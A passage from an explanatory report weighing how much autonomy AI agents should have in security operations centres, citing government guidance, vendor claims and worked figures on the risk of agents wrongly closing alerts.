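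Advice on AI agents is similar. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on adopting them. The guidance keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that an agent's autonomy should increase only as confidence in the agent and the methods for checking it mature.

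The Australian guidance from May 2026 recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", but it also accepts autonomous actions that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Read literally, the first recommendation would require a person to approve isolating a laptop, because that changes the state of the network. The two recommendations are compatible if approving a type of action in advance counts as human approval, which the guidance leaves open.

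### The dispute over autonomy

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that people are too slow and too few. Edward Wu, chief executive of Dropzone AI, which sells an AI system that investigates alerts, says that human analysts "can't keep pace on their own". The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using that system worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. But the study compared analysts with and without assistance, so it doesn't show that the system could safely act alone.

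Bono makes a more specific argument for letting Microsoft's agent close emails it judges harmless, as the product already does. Analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict usually agree with it, so their review adds little and takes time away from the dangerous emails. Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they reviewed only emails the agent had flagged, assuming the agent made no mistakes. If 80% of its malicious verdicts were right and it caught 80% of malicious emails, the improvement would still be about fivefold.

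Letting an agent close emails saves time but lets some malicious ones through. At Bono's rates, about 119 of 1,000 emails would be malicious, and an agent that catches 80% of them would close the other 24 along with 857 harmless ones. Analysts who reviewed all 881 closed emails would catch about 13 of the 24 if they saw the agent's verdict and about 20 if they didn't. Whether catching 13 malicious emails justifies 881 reviews depends on how much harm each email could do. Given these rates, an option that would take less work than Bono's is to have people review a sample without showing them the verdict.

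Those who favour strict limits warn that a system's apparent confidence can hide its errors. Antipov, in an article on a site that carries advertising from security vendors, would let AI investigate on its own but place tighter limits on its right to block systems, remove people's access and close cases. SecurityBrief US reports a similar warning from the security company Secure.com, which recommends that people review automatically closed alerts and search for attacks that triggered no alert. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 63% of the 536 professionals in a SANS survey had seen significant shortcomings in AI used to detect or respond to threats.

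The two sides disagree less about isolating a single laptop than about closing alerts. The owner of a needlessly isolated laptop will soon complain, but a wrongly closed alert may produce no sign of trouble until the attacker has finished. On current evidence, the case for autonomy is therefore stronger for brief, narrow containment than for closing alerts.

Commercial products are nevertheless taking over much of the triage. *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Triage Agent handles about 80% of Defender alerts. *MaxPatrol O2 уже закрывает 68% инцидентов без аналитика и целится в 90%* (Antipov, 2026) reports that MaxPatrol O2, from the Russian company Positive Technologies, closes 68% of incidents without an analyst, with a target of 90%. Neither percentage shows how many of the cases were real attacks. To be 95% confident that fewer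 than one in 1,000 closed cases was an attack, a customer would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen closed cases and find no attacks.
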